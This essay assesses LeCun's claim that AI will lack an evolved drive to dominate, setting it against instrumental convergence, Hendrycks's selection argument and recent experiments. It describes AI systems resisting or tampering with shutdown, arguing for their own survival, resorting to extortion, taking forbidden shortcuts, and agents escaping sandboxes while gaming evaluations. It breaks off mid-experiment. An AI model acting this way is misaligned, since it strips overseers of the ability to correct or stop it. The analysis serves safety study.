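# Yann LeCun's claim that AI will lack the evolved drive to dominate

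## What did LeCun claim, and what does the argument assume?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and one of the founders of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that underlies nearly all current AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. For years he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which he founded to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. He thinks large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are a dead end, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

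*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is the only one of the three prizewinners who is not deeply worried about the risks of AI. One of his longest-standing reasons is that people want power over each other because they descend from social animals that lived in hierarchies. Machines have no such ancestry, and engineers have no reason to give them that desire, so he concludes that even machines much smarter than humans will keep working for us.

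LeCun claims that natural selection gave people a drive to dominate, a lasting motive to gain power over others for its own sake, and that AI will lack it. In natural selection, living things vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the traits of the more prolific ones spread, without anyone setting a target. An AI system, by contrast, has an objective, which is what its developers build or train it to achieve. They usually write the objective as a score, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the system to raise that score. The score might be games won for a chess program or, at first, accuracy in predicting the next word for a language model.

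### The claim from 2019 to 2026

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made this argument in a 2019 Scientific American blog essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain rank, and rank brought offspring. Intelligence itself, they wrote, is a means of reaching goals and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Natural selection gave organisms their most basic goals, survival and reproduction. AI systems never went through it, so they can be intelligent without any instinct to survive. LeCun and Zador still saw risks in AI. They expected armies to use it and some workers to lose their jobs to it, but with people in command throughout.

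LeCun repeated the argument many times in 2023 and changed it. Shortly before a public debate in Toronto on 22 June, he told Rudyard Griffiths in an interview for The Hub that people form relationships of dominance and submission because they are a social species with a hierarchical organisation, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans, he said, are not such a species and have no desire to dominate anybody. The 2019 essay had traced the urge to dominate to the survival instinct. If LeCun is right about orangutans, the survival instinct can't fully explain the urge, because orangutans have that instinct too. The difference has to come from living in ranked groups, the cause he has mostly named since.

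The debate's resolution was that AI research and development poses an existential threat, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio and Max Tegmark of MIT argued for the resolution, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Von Wendt, who openly supported Bengio and Tegmark, summarised the debate in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). By that account, LeCun argued that engineers will make AI docile and that intelligence does not go with dominance, and he rated the danger as low as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

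The audience backed the resolution, which LeCun opposed, by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) awards his side the win for that three-point swing. But the voting system had apparently broken down, and the organisers collected the second vote by email from an unknown number of people. An early count had put it at 61% to 39%. A shift that small, under those conditions, is poor evidence that LeCun persuaded anyone.

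LeCun continued to make the argument through the year. In a social-media post, which The Decoder's *'Apex species'* summarised, he granted that machines will one day be more intelligent than people in every domain. He said humans would still be the "apex species" because they will set the machines' goals, and developers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he added that the most intelligent people are mostly not the ones who want to lead. In October, according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023), he told the Financial Times that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein would have been rich and powerful, but he was neither.

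LeCun gave the fullest version of this claim when he spoke to TIME again on 26 January 2024. He said that evolution hardwired the drive for domination, or at least for influence, into some humans, but that AI systems will be subservient because "We set their goals". He added that building in a wish to dominate would be stupid, and also useless because nobody would buy the product.

Most of these statements describe what machines will lack, but in posts from his time at Meta, LeCun also described drives they will have. He wrote that evolution gave people drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants will get "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Harrison Dupré quotes the posts in *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. Some readers thought they echoed old justifications for slavery and colonialism, and LeCun replied that he did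 not believe in any "natural" hierarchy. Harrison Dupré called this a contradiction, but it need not be one, because evolution could leave people ready to form hierarchies without determining who belongs at the top.

He returned to the subject of built-in drives in August 2025, after Hinton proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own plan, objective-driven AI, in which a system can act only to complete objectives that people give it, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*, he considered submission to humans and empathy the essential guardrails, and described such hardwired rules as "the AI equivalent of instinct or drives". The Decoder quoted some simpler rules, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

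In India in February 2026, LeCun repeated the staff comparison. He said in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) that everyone will manage a staff of intelligent machines, which may be smarter than their managers, much as graduate students are often smarter than their professor. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction on different grounds. In *Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction*, Park (2026) reported in Korean that LeCun said current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly. Those claims are about ability and timing, and both could be false without affecting the evolutionary argument.

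### The four premises

Put together, LeCun's statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Intelligence supplies the means to reach a goal and does not supply the goal.
2. The human urge to dominate comes from evolution in a social species with hierarchies.
3. AI systems do not pass through natural selection.
4. Designers choose the objectives of AI systems, and they will choose subservience.

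Suppose everything on this list is true except the claim about designers. Then intelligence alone will not make a machine seek power, and machines lack the evolutionary history that led people to seek it. So a machine need not have a drive to dominate, but some machines might still get one from another source. Aircraft can fly even though, unlike birds, they did not evolve. To conclude that no machine will have the drive, LeCun would need to show that natural selection is its only possible source, and his statements about orangutans and Einstein do not show that.

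LeCun fills the gap by relying on the designers. In his posts about hardwired submission, the argument rests on engineers succeeding in making AI submissive, rather than on AI's lack of an evolutionary history. That is a prediction about companies and their products, and it needs separate support.

LeCun argues, in part, that firms have no reason to sell an assistant that competes with its customers, because customers do not want one. This seems right, but it covers only developers who want to please customers, and only faults that customers can notice. TIME's interviewer asked about a person with the urge to dominate who programs that goal into an AI. LeCun answered that smarter, good AIs would take the bad ones down, as police and armies do. This retreats considerably from the claim that no AI will try to dominate to a prediction that those that try will lose, which the argument about evolution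 does not support.

The argument also assumes that developers can reliably give an AI system the objectives they intend. LeCun acknowledged this difficulty before the Toronto debate, when he told The Hub that language models like ChatGPT are "intrinsically unsafe". He said he had a potential solution, but nobody had built it, so nobody knew whether it worked. He bet that such models would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. By October 2026, according to Park, he was saying that developers can fine-tune language models to keep them from giving dangerous answers. This is more reassuring, but preventing dangerous answers is a much smaller achievement than reliably choosing a system's objective.

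LeCun usually compares AI to jet engines, which engineers made extremely safe through decades of work. In 2023, TIME's editors added a note to this comparison saying that thousands of passengers had died during the trial and error that led to modern aviation safety. The comparison supports the idea that engineers can eventually make AI safe, but it is less reassuring about the systems they build before then.

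The same difficulty arises with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed leaky, "horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and called such incidents totally preventable. If he is right about the cause, the break-in is no evidence of a drive to dominate. But by his own account, one of the leading AI companies failed at a basic part of the job, which is evidence against the competent design his argument relies on.

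### Apes, elephants and human leaders

LeCun uses animals and people to argue that intelligence and the drive to dominate can exist without each other. The orangutan is his favourite example, and he has simplified it over time. In 2019 he and Zador wrote that orangutans live largely alone, that females do not seek dominance, and that competing males occasionally fight over females. By 2023 he was saying that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. Field biologists' accounts fit the earlier version better. Fully grown males, the ones with large cheek pads, threaten and sometimes attack each other, and a male who prevails in an area gains better access to fertile females.

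Chimpanzees fit the argument well, since males put great effort into gaining rank and high-ranking males tend to father more young. Orangutans and chimpanzees are both good problem-solvers, so the difference in their social lives suggests that something other than intelligence determines how strongly an animal seeks rank.

In their 2019 essay, LeCun and Zador also noted that female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear dominance hierarchy. De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer (2017) support this in *Fission-fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants in a productive habitat*, but female African savannah elephants do form hierarchies, based on age. The researchers linked the difference to food and climate, since the Asian population they studied lived in a richer, steadier habitat with less to fight over. LeCun and Zador also noted that male Asian elephants live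 in looser groups than females and frequently fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate.

Male orangutans and male elephants fit poorly with LeCun's later wording, because they contend for dominance without the tight, ranked group that he treats as its source. Like chimpanzees, they compete over something scarce that one animal can keep from another. The biology therefore fits a broader premise, that natural selection favours dominance where such contests are advantageous, and a hierarchical society is one such setting. Broadening the premise makes little difference for a machine that competes with nobody, but it matters more for the argument of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects AI systems to compete.

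*Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples of people and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a modest correlation, corresponding to about 7% of the variation between people, but it is positive, so the idea that leaders tend to be less clever looks wrong. However, the studies measured who led and how well, whereas LeCun was mostly talking about who wants to lead. Intelligence could be weakly linked to leading without being linked at all to wanting to lead, and a single example, Einstein, can't settle whether it is.

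TIME's interviewer raised a stronger objection than any correlation between intelligence and wanting power. He said that perhaps the smartest people do not crave power, but the people who do crave it end up with it. If the same is true of machines, the docility of most systems would be little reassurance if a few were different. The interviewer also remarked that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species. LeCun replied that people will set the machines' goals, which again relies on his premise about designers.

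LeCun's case that machines need not dominate would survive even if every intelligent animal turned out to be domineering. He could attribute that behavior to natural selection, which shaped all of those animals but not machines. He also doesn't need zoology to show that intelligence and goals are separate, since a chess program can beat any human player with an objective limited to the game. The examples show that an intelligent creature without the urge to dominate is possible, but a single scientist with no desire to be anyone's boss, as LeCun described himself to TIME, would be enough to show that.

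Even if LeCun is right about all the animals, they don't support the claim that machines will not dominate. No engineer gave the orangutan its temperament, so its example doesn't show whether engineers can give a machine the temperament they intend. It also doesn't show whether a machine without any urge to dominate might still have reasons to seek power. Both are questions about how AI systems pursue their objectives.

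## Could an AI seek power without a built-in drive to dominate?

A machine with no built-in drive for power might still seek it as a means to another goal, just as people have reason to seek money whether they want to build a hospital or buy a yacht. In AI, this idea is called instrumental convergence, a thesis that Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2014. It holds that very different goals give a capable system reason to pursue the same subgoals. The usual examples are staying switched on, acquiring resources and stopping anyone from changing its goals. If the thesis is right, AI could seek power even if LeCun is correct that it will lack an evolved drive to dominate.

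### The 2019 exchange

LeCun met this objection as soon as he shared his and Zador's essay on Facebook in September 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread. A commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it making money. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the simpler example of a robot that wants only to fetch coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button to disable that person first, its best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation and said the robot would not need hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

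LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and can be turned off. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent not to include a way to correct the objective later. If all that failed, he said, people could build a second machine solely to neutralise the rogue one, and the second would win because specialised machines beat general ones. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true but doesn't mean carmakers will leave out the brakes. He also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives.

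Zador questioned whether attacking people would be a robot's best plan, since people retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself more gently, for instance by putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

Russell said that developers already build machines with bad objectives, such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw an ordinary mistake that people had corrected. Both readings are fair, but unlike Russell's coffee robot, the feed could not resist correction, so the Facebook case provides little evidence about whether people could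 correct the robot in time.

Bengio, who in effect moderated the thread, thought the central dispute was whether people can close the gap between the objectives they give machines and what they really want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. The figure was illustrative, and nobody in the thread tried to estimate the real probability. LeCun accepted that people cannot predict every consequence of an objective and must be able to update it, but he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Bengio worried that more powerful systems would exploit flaws more easily and do more damage, leaving people less time to react.

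### Working through the coffee example

A milder version, in which the robot can disable only its own off switch, shows what each side gets right. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, failing is worth 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot's expected value is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1.0 if it disables it. A guardrail that subtracts a penalty of more than 0.1 for disabling the switch makes leaving it alone the better choice.

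| Value of the task | Penalty | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.9 | 1.0 | disable |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | leave alone |
| 10 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 9.8 | disable |

Russell is right that the robot can disable its off switch without any drive to dominate, or even to survive. One simple penalty term in the objective can stop it, as LeCun says, but the robot will still disable the switch whenever the chance of being switched off, multiplied by the value of the task, exceeds the penalty. With these numbers, that means any task worth more than 2. To set a large enough penalty, the designer therefore has to know in advance how much the task could be worth.

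The designer could instead forbid the robot from ever disabling the switch. No task could then outweigh the rule, but someone would still have to define "disabling", and the definition might not cover talking the owner out of pressing the switch. Making the robot want to be switched off has a similar problem. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) defends that approach but acknowledges an earlier objection that such a system would have reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than critics do.

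Unlike a fixed penalty, the retaliation Zador mentions can deter a robot from tampering with its switch however much its task is worth. Suppose people would stop the robot 20% of the time if it tampered. Tampering then gives it an 80% chance of success, against 90% for leaving the switch alone, so it leaves the switch alone whether the task is worth 1 or 10. This holds only while people are more likely to stop a robot that tampers than one that doesn't, so retaliation wouldn't deter a robot that people could neither catch nor overpower.

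LeCun is also right that the motive ends when the task ends, but an open-ended objective, like that of Olds's trading program, has no such end point. Suppose the program can earn 1 a day for 100 days, with a 10% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is about 9. If it disables the switch, it earns 100, so only a penalty above 91 would make disabling the switch the worse option.

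The arithmetic doesn't support LeCun's claim that subgoals are weak. The robot protects its switch exactly as strongly as its task warrants. LeCun's evidence was that orangutans don't dominate each other, but an animal that lives mostly alone may have little to gain from dominance. A subgoal is easier to remove than a hardwired drive because it goes away when it stops being useful, but it can still be strong until then.

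All of this assumes a machine that predicts the results of its actions and picks the plan with the highest score. LeCun told Russell in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous in that way and that nobody had a good design for one, though he has since proposed a design himself.

### Objective-driven AI

In objective-driven AI, a person specifies a target and the system works out how to reach it. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes a system with a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. The system then searches for a sequence of actions that should lead to the target. LeCun would add guardrails that rule out harmful plans during the search. He contrasts this approach with language models, which developers train on examples of good answers that can never cover every question.

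Hard guardrails would improve on the penalty in the coffee example, since a valuable task could not outweigh them. But a system that searches for the best way to reach a target is much closer to Russell's robot than a chatbot is. It would be good at finding plans its designers had not thought of, including some that their guardrails failed to exclude.

LeCun's more detailed description raises another difficulty. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his account of an "intrinsic cost" module, where designers can hardwire basic drives. The agent's ultimate goal is to minimise this cost over the long run, which sounds more like the trading program's goal than the coffee errand. LeCun's examples of possible drives include empathy, keeping a full energy supply and influencing the state of the world. Designers need not include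 any of these, but a robot with a hardwired need for a full battery would have something close to a survival instinct without having evolved it.

Bengio set out a broader objection in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argues that engineers do not directly design an AI's behaviour, only how it learns. They give it a main goal and an approximate description of what is unacceptable, probably in ordinary language. If the goal is easy to reach without violating any interpretation of the rules, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI has to look for a way to satisfy both, and is likely to find one that obeys the letter of the rules but not their spirit. Corporate lawyers do the same with laws, and legislators patch the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch the loopholes that a superhuman AI found.

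LeCun can reply that he would build guardrails in rather than have the system learn them. This is convincing for a rule against a robot swinging its arm near people, since engineers can measure the distance. It is less convincing for submission and empathy, the two guardrails he considers essential, because nobody knows how to write either as a formula. In the 2019 thread, he said that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that their handlers could teach them to behave. Bengio's objection applies fully to that part. LeCun also suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives, much as some neural networks are trained to fool a second network that evaluates their output. Bengio answered that such evaluators tend to be biased, and that training against one that never changes does not work.

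Hinton expects attempts to keep machines permanently subservient to fail, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He proposes instead giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it treats people as a mother treats her child. LeCun agrees that AI should be built to care for people, but he still expects humans to be the boss, unlike the child in Hinton's comparison.

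### Which AI systems does the claim cover?

LeCun is confident mainly about machines of his own design and has a much lower opinion of language models. He explained why in a February 2026 post, which *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces. According to LeCun, Bengio had said at a summit in Delhi that AI should make predictions without any goal, since goals could give it dangerous drives and desires. LeCun completely disagreed, writing that no system can do anything useful without an objective, and that language models are unsafe precisely because they lack objectives and "merely emulate the humans" whose text they learned from. He proposed objective-driven AI as the remedy.

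This is a large concession. If language models are unsafe because they imitate people, a machine can acquire human drives without evolving them, by learning from text written by people who fought for rank. LeCun's evolutionary argument therefore gives little reassurance about the systems most people use now.

He also overstates how far those systems lack objectives. In his conversation with Manyika, he described developers adjusting language models so that good answers get higher scores, and said that some systems generate many answers and select the best, a primitive form of search. Many of these systems now act as agents, carrying out tasks on computers with little supervision. In April 2026, LeCun complained that modern AI has no concept of how its actions might affect the world, even as everyone talks about agents (Brown University, 2026). An agent that pursues a task without understanding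 the consequences does not fit the safe design he has in mind.

Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, which he is developing at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. It would give truthful answers and have no goals of its own. According to Fortune (2026), he worries that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives and learn to mislead. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that his system would rely on a predictor trained without reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful actions. Wiblin, the interviewer, compared it to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather.

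LeCun and Bengio disagree partly about words, as the weather model shows. Its developers train it to be accurate, so it has an objective in one sense, but it doesn't plan actions to change the weather. LeCun would be wrong to call such a system useless, but he is right that a forecast can't do the work of the intelligent staff he wants everyone to have. Bengio's approach might help with LeCun's. In his talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggested using predictors as monitors that reject dangerous outputs from AI agents, which would make them a kind of guardrail.

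### Do current models try to preserve themselves?

An AI model that resists shutdown could have a lasting drive to survive, but it could also be protecting a task, imitating people, or confused about what its users want. Experiments can partly distinguish these explanations. Resistance caused by a lasting drive should continue after the task ends and despite clear orders, while resistance caused by confusion should stop when the instructions improve.

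Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested this in July 2025 with a modified version of an experiment by the nonprofit Palisade Research. A model had to solve a series of maths problems, but partway through it learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately requested the next problem in only 7% of 1,000 runs. That figure overstates its resistance, because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including trying to hand in its answers early. When they told the model beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. When they made clear that this took priority over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even after they said that a newer model would replace it. Given the clear instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs.

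All three models also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths, as LeCun had predicted for the coffee robot. The researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions, though they could not rule out a mild preference for survival. A critic in the comments replied that the models were still reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts, but gave more weight to explicit orders. One of the researchers accepted this only in the narrow sense that the models were protecting the task at hand, and saw no evidence of a general tendency. On this reading, the results support Russell about why a machine might resist and LeCun about how easily people can stop it, at least for models from early 2025. The results are also somewhat hard to interpret because Gemini often interpreted the shutdown as a possible part of a puzzle.

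*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a broader test, found less misbehaviour. It gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's computing credits or interfering with a scheduled shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86, and the other eight took it in about 2% of their runs. Blocking the approved method raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, which fits the idea that models take such shortcuts to finish the task. But telling them that success was critical had no comparable effect, whereas the coffee robot becomes more dangerous as the stakes rise. Perhaps current models don't weigh benefits and risks as the robot does, or perhaps calling a task critical doesn't make them value it more.

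The highest rates come from *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026), which tested what 23 models recommended in 1,000 scenarios where a slightly better system could replace an existing one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as its replacement. The researchers counted how often a model argued against the replacement in the first role and for it in the second. Most models did this more than 40% of the time, and rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

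This looks more like role-playing than self-protection. A model that argued for whichever side it was on would get the maximum score. More reasoning also reduced the bias, from 85.6% to 41.6% in one small Qwen model. If the models were working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should strengthen the bias.

Other evidence points to imitation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased the language of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and attributed this to how often people write about survival. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a well-known experiment in which some of sixteen models in simulated workplaces resorted to extortion when they faced shutdown. Imitation would not make such behavior less dangerous, and Bengio takes these results more seriously. He told the Wall Street Journal that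 an AI forced to choose might let a human die to preserve its goals, according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Imitation does not explain everything either. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that choosing to stay on does not prove a motive. But it also cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which more training on human feedback made models express a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them, which fits a subgoal better than a drive to dominate.

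None of these experiments has found a model that seeks power over people for its own sake. But developers can train a model to argue for its own survival without rewarding it for surviving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short example conversations in which an assistant explained what its shutdown would destroy, such as unfinished work. When researchers tested the models in 36 new scenarios, the strongest version of the training produced the most self-preserving behaviour. In one conversation the model clearly argued for its survival, though it neither refused to shut down nor deceived anyone. So whether a model lacks a survival instinct depends on its training, and developers could give it one by accident or on purpose.

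## Could competition produce selfish AI that nobody designed?

AI could also become more selfish without anyone training it to, if companies keep copying the systems that beat the competition. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. If he is right, AI systems do go through natural selection, and LeCun's third premise is false.

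Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, addresses LeCun and Zador's view without mentioning LeCun or citing their 2019 essay. He writes that some researchers may think selfish behaviours "would have to be intentionally designed or engineered", and replies that selection can produce them anyway. He and LeCun appear not to have debated this point directly. *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes what the essay says about natural selection, then presents Hendrycks's paper as a reason to doubt it.

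Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean tending to spread one's own information at the expense of others. An animal's information is its genes, and an AI's is its code, its trained parameters or its ways of behaving. Selfishness in this sense doesn't require intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that did it left more offspring.

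### Selection without biology

Darwin worked out natural selection decades before anyone knew what DNA did, and the theory doesn't depend on it. Hendrycks uses a test from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who identified three conditions for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ from each other.
2. Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

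Web browsers meet all three conditions. People preferred Chrome to Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually moved to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. A successful design spread to a competitor even though browsers don't have offspring.

AI systems vary because many developers build them and customers give them different goals and rules. Developers also carry much over from one model to the next. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before, and they imitate successful rivals. An AI system's fitness is the rate at which people or other systems copy, keep or imitate it, and this rate clearly differs between systems.

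Hendrycks is right that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, but so do many harmless things. His appendix lists musical genres, car designs and legal systems. He replies that most of these cannot act for themselves or would disappear without people, whereas AI agents can act and might one day survive without people.

### Why would less scrupulous agents spread?

Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law, and another telling its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable things the first can't, so it will tend to earn more. Other companies will then copy it.

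Other traits could help a system spread even though its users would not choose them. A system that only seems useful can spread as well as one that is useful if users can't tell the difference. Being hard to remove also helps, because a company will drop an AI it can easily do without before one that runs its daily operations. *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023) predicts that people "will select against AIs that are easy to turn off". The surviving systems would be hard to shut down even if none of them had a survival instinct.

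His best historical evidence is the change from programs like Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, to deep learning. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they can't do the same with language models or with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The newer systems are more versatile and more capable. Developers wanted that performance, and the opacity was an unwanted side effect.

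However, having fewer options can be an advantage. A company might pay more for an agent it knows will never cheat, since an agent willing to deceive regulators for its owner might also deceive its owner. Agents that are willing to cheat spread faster only if their extra profits outweigh the penalties and the lost trust.

### Would AI have reasons to help people?

Natural selection can favour helpfulness too. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for group members that failed to feed that night. Hendrycks examines the main ways such behaviour evolves and concludes that most would not protect people.

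Reciprocity means that an animal helps another that will repay it, or earns a reputation that brings help from others. It would protect people from AI only while they have something to offer it. Hendrycks expects AI to become so capable that involving humans would slow it down, and he notes that people cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens. That could eventually be true, but people currently supply AI's chips, electricity and customers, so this part of his argument concerns a much later stage.

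Kinship works differently. An animal that helps its relatives also helps copies of its own genes. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper.

Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so kin selection favours helping a sibling only if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. If the relatedness between AI and people is close to zero, practically no benefit to people is large enough for kin selection to favour AI that helps them. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) AI systems could be much more closely related to each other, so kin selection might make them favour their own kind over us. Competition between groups has the same drawback, because AI-only groups would beat mixed groups once people stopped contributing anything.

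Hendrycks also doubts that smarter AI would reason its way to kindness. For that to happen, moral truths would have to be discoverable through reason, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the AI would have to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three.

### A model of the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen objected, in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, that Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without an actual model. Cowen wanted a model to account for people copying and recommending AIs that please them. He also thought people could control AI the way they manage human workers, with contracts that tie rewards to results. People would stop investing in an AI that did no useful work.

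Hendrycks does refer to a suitable model, the Price equation, but he doesn't work through an example. Its simple form is:

change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait ÷ average fitness

The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Suppose 10% of agents are lax, and they leave 1.1 copies for every 1.0 that strict agents leave. If lax agents score 1 and strict agents score 0, the average score is the lax share of the population.

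- Average fitness is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.01.
- The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.1 − 1.0) = 0.009.
- The change is 0.009 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.009.

The share of lax agents therefore rises from 10% to 10.9% in one generation. This small gain compounds, and lax agents become a majority in the 24th generation.

Now suppose that customers, regulators or developers catch and remove some of the lax copies. The lax agents' advantage disappears when 1.1 × (1 − share removed) = 1, which is when about 9.1% are removed, and they decline if the share removed is higher.

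| Lax copies removed | Lax share after 1 generation | After 10 | After 24 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10.9% | 22.4% | 52.3% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 14.7% | 24.2% | 50.1% |
| 15% | 9.4% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but Cowen and Hendrycks do disagree about the sign of the covariance between ruthlessness and fitness. Cowen expects it to be negative, at least while people do the choosing, and Hendrycks expects it to be positive. Lewontin's conditions are compatible with either, so the direction of the evolutionary pressure is still an open question, although Hendrycks says the only question left is how intense it will be.

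Cowen's point is strongest when the customer would be the victim, since nobody wants an assistant that cheats them. A company may be less bothered by an agent that cheats its competitors or the tax authorities, and may prefer not to investigate. Contracts have a similar weakness, because they can reward only results the employer can see. In both cases, agents that cheat will become less common only if someone other than their owner can detect and punish them often enough.

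The speed depends on what counts as a generation. At two major model releases a year, 24 generations would take 12 years, which leaves time to notice the trend and respond. If a company rewrote its agents' instructions every night, 24 generations would take less than a month. Hendrycks expects generations to become very short as AI systems begin to modify themselves.

### What happens when AI agents compete?

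In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) criticize warnings about AI evolution, including Hendrycks's, as largely abstract, and they report an experiment. They gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before each question. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a randomly reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

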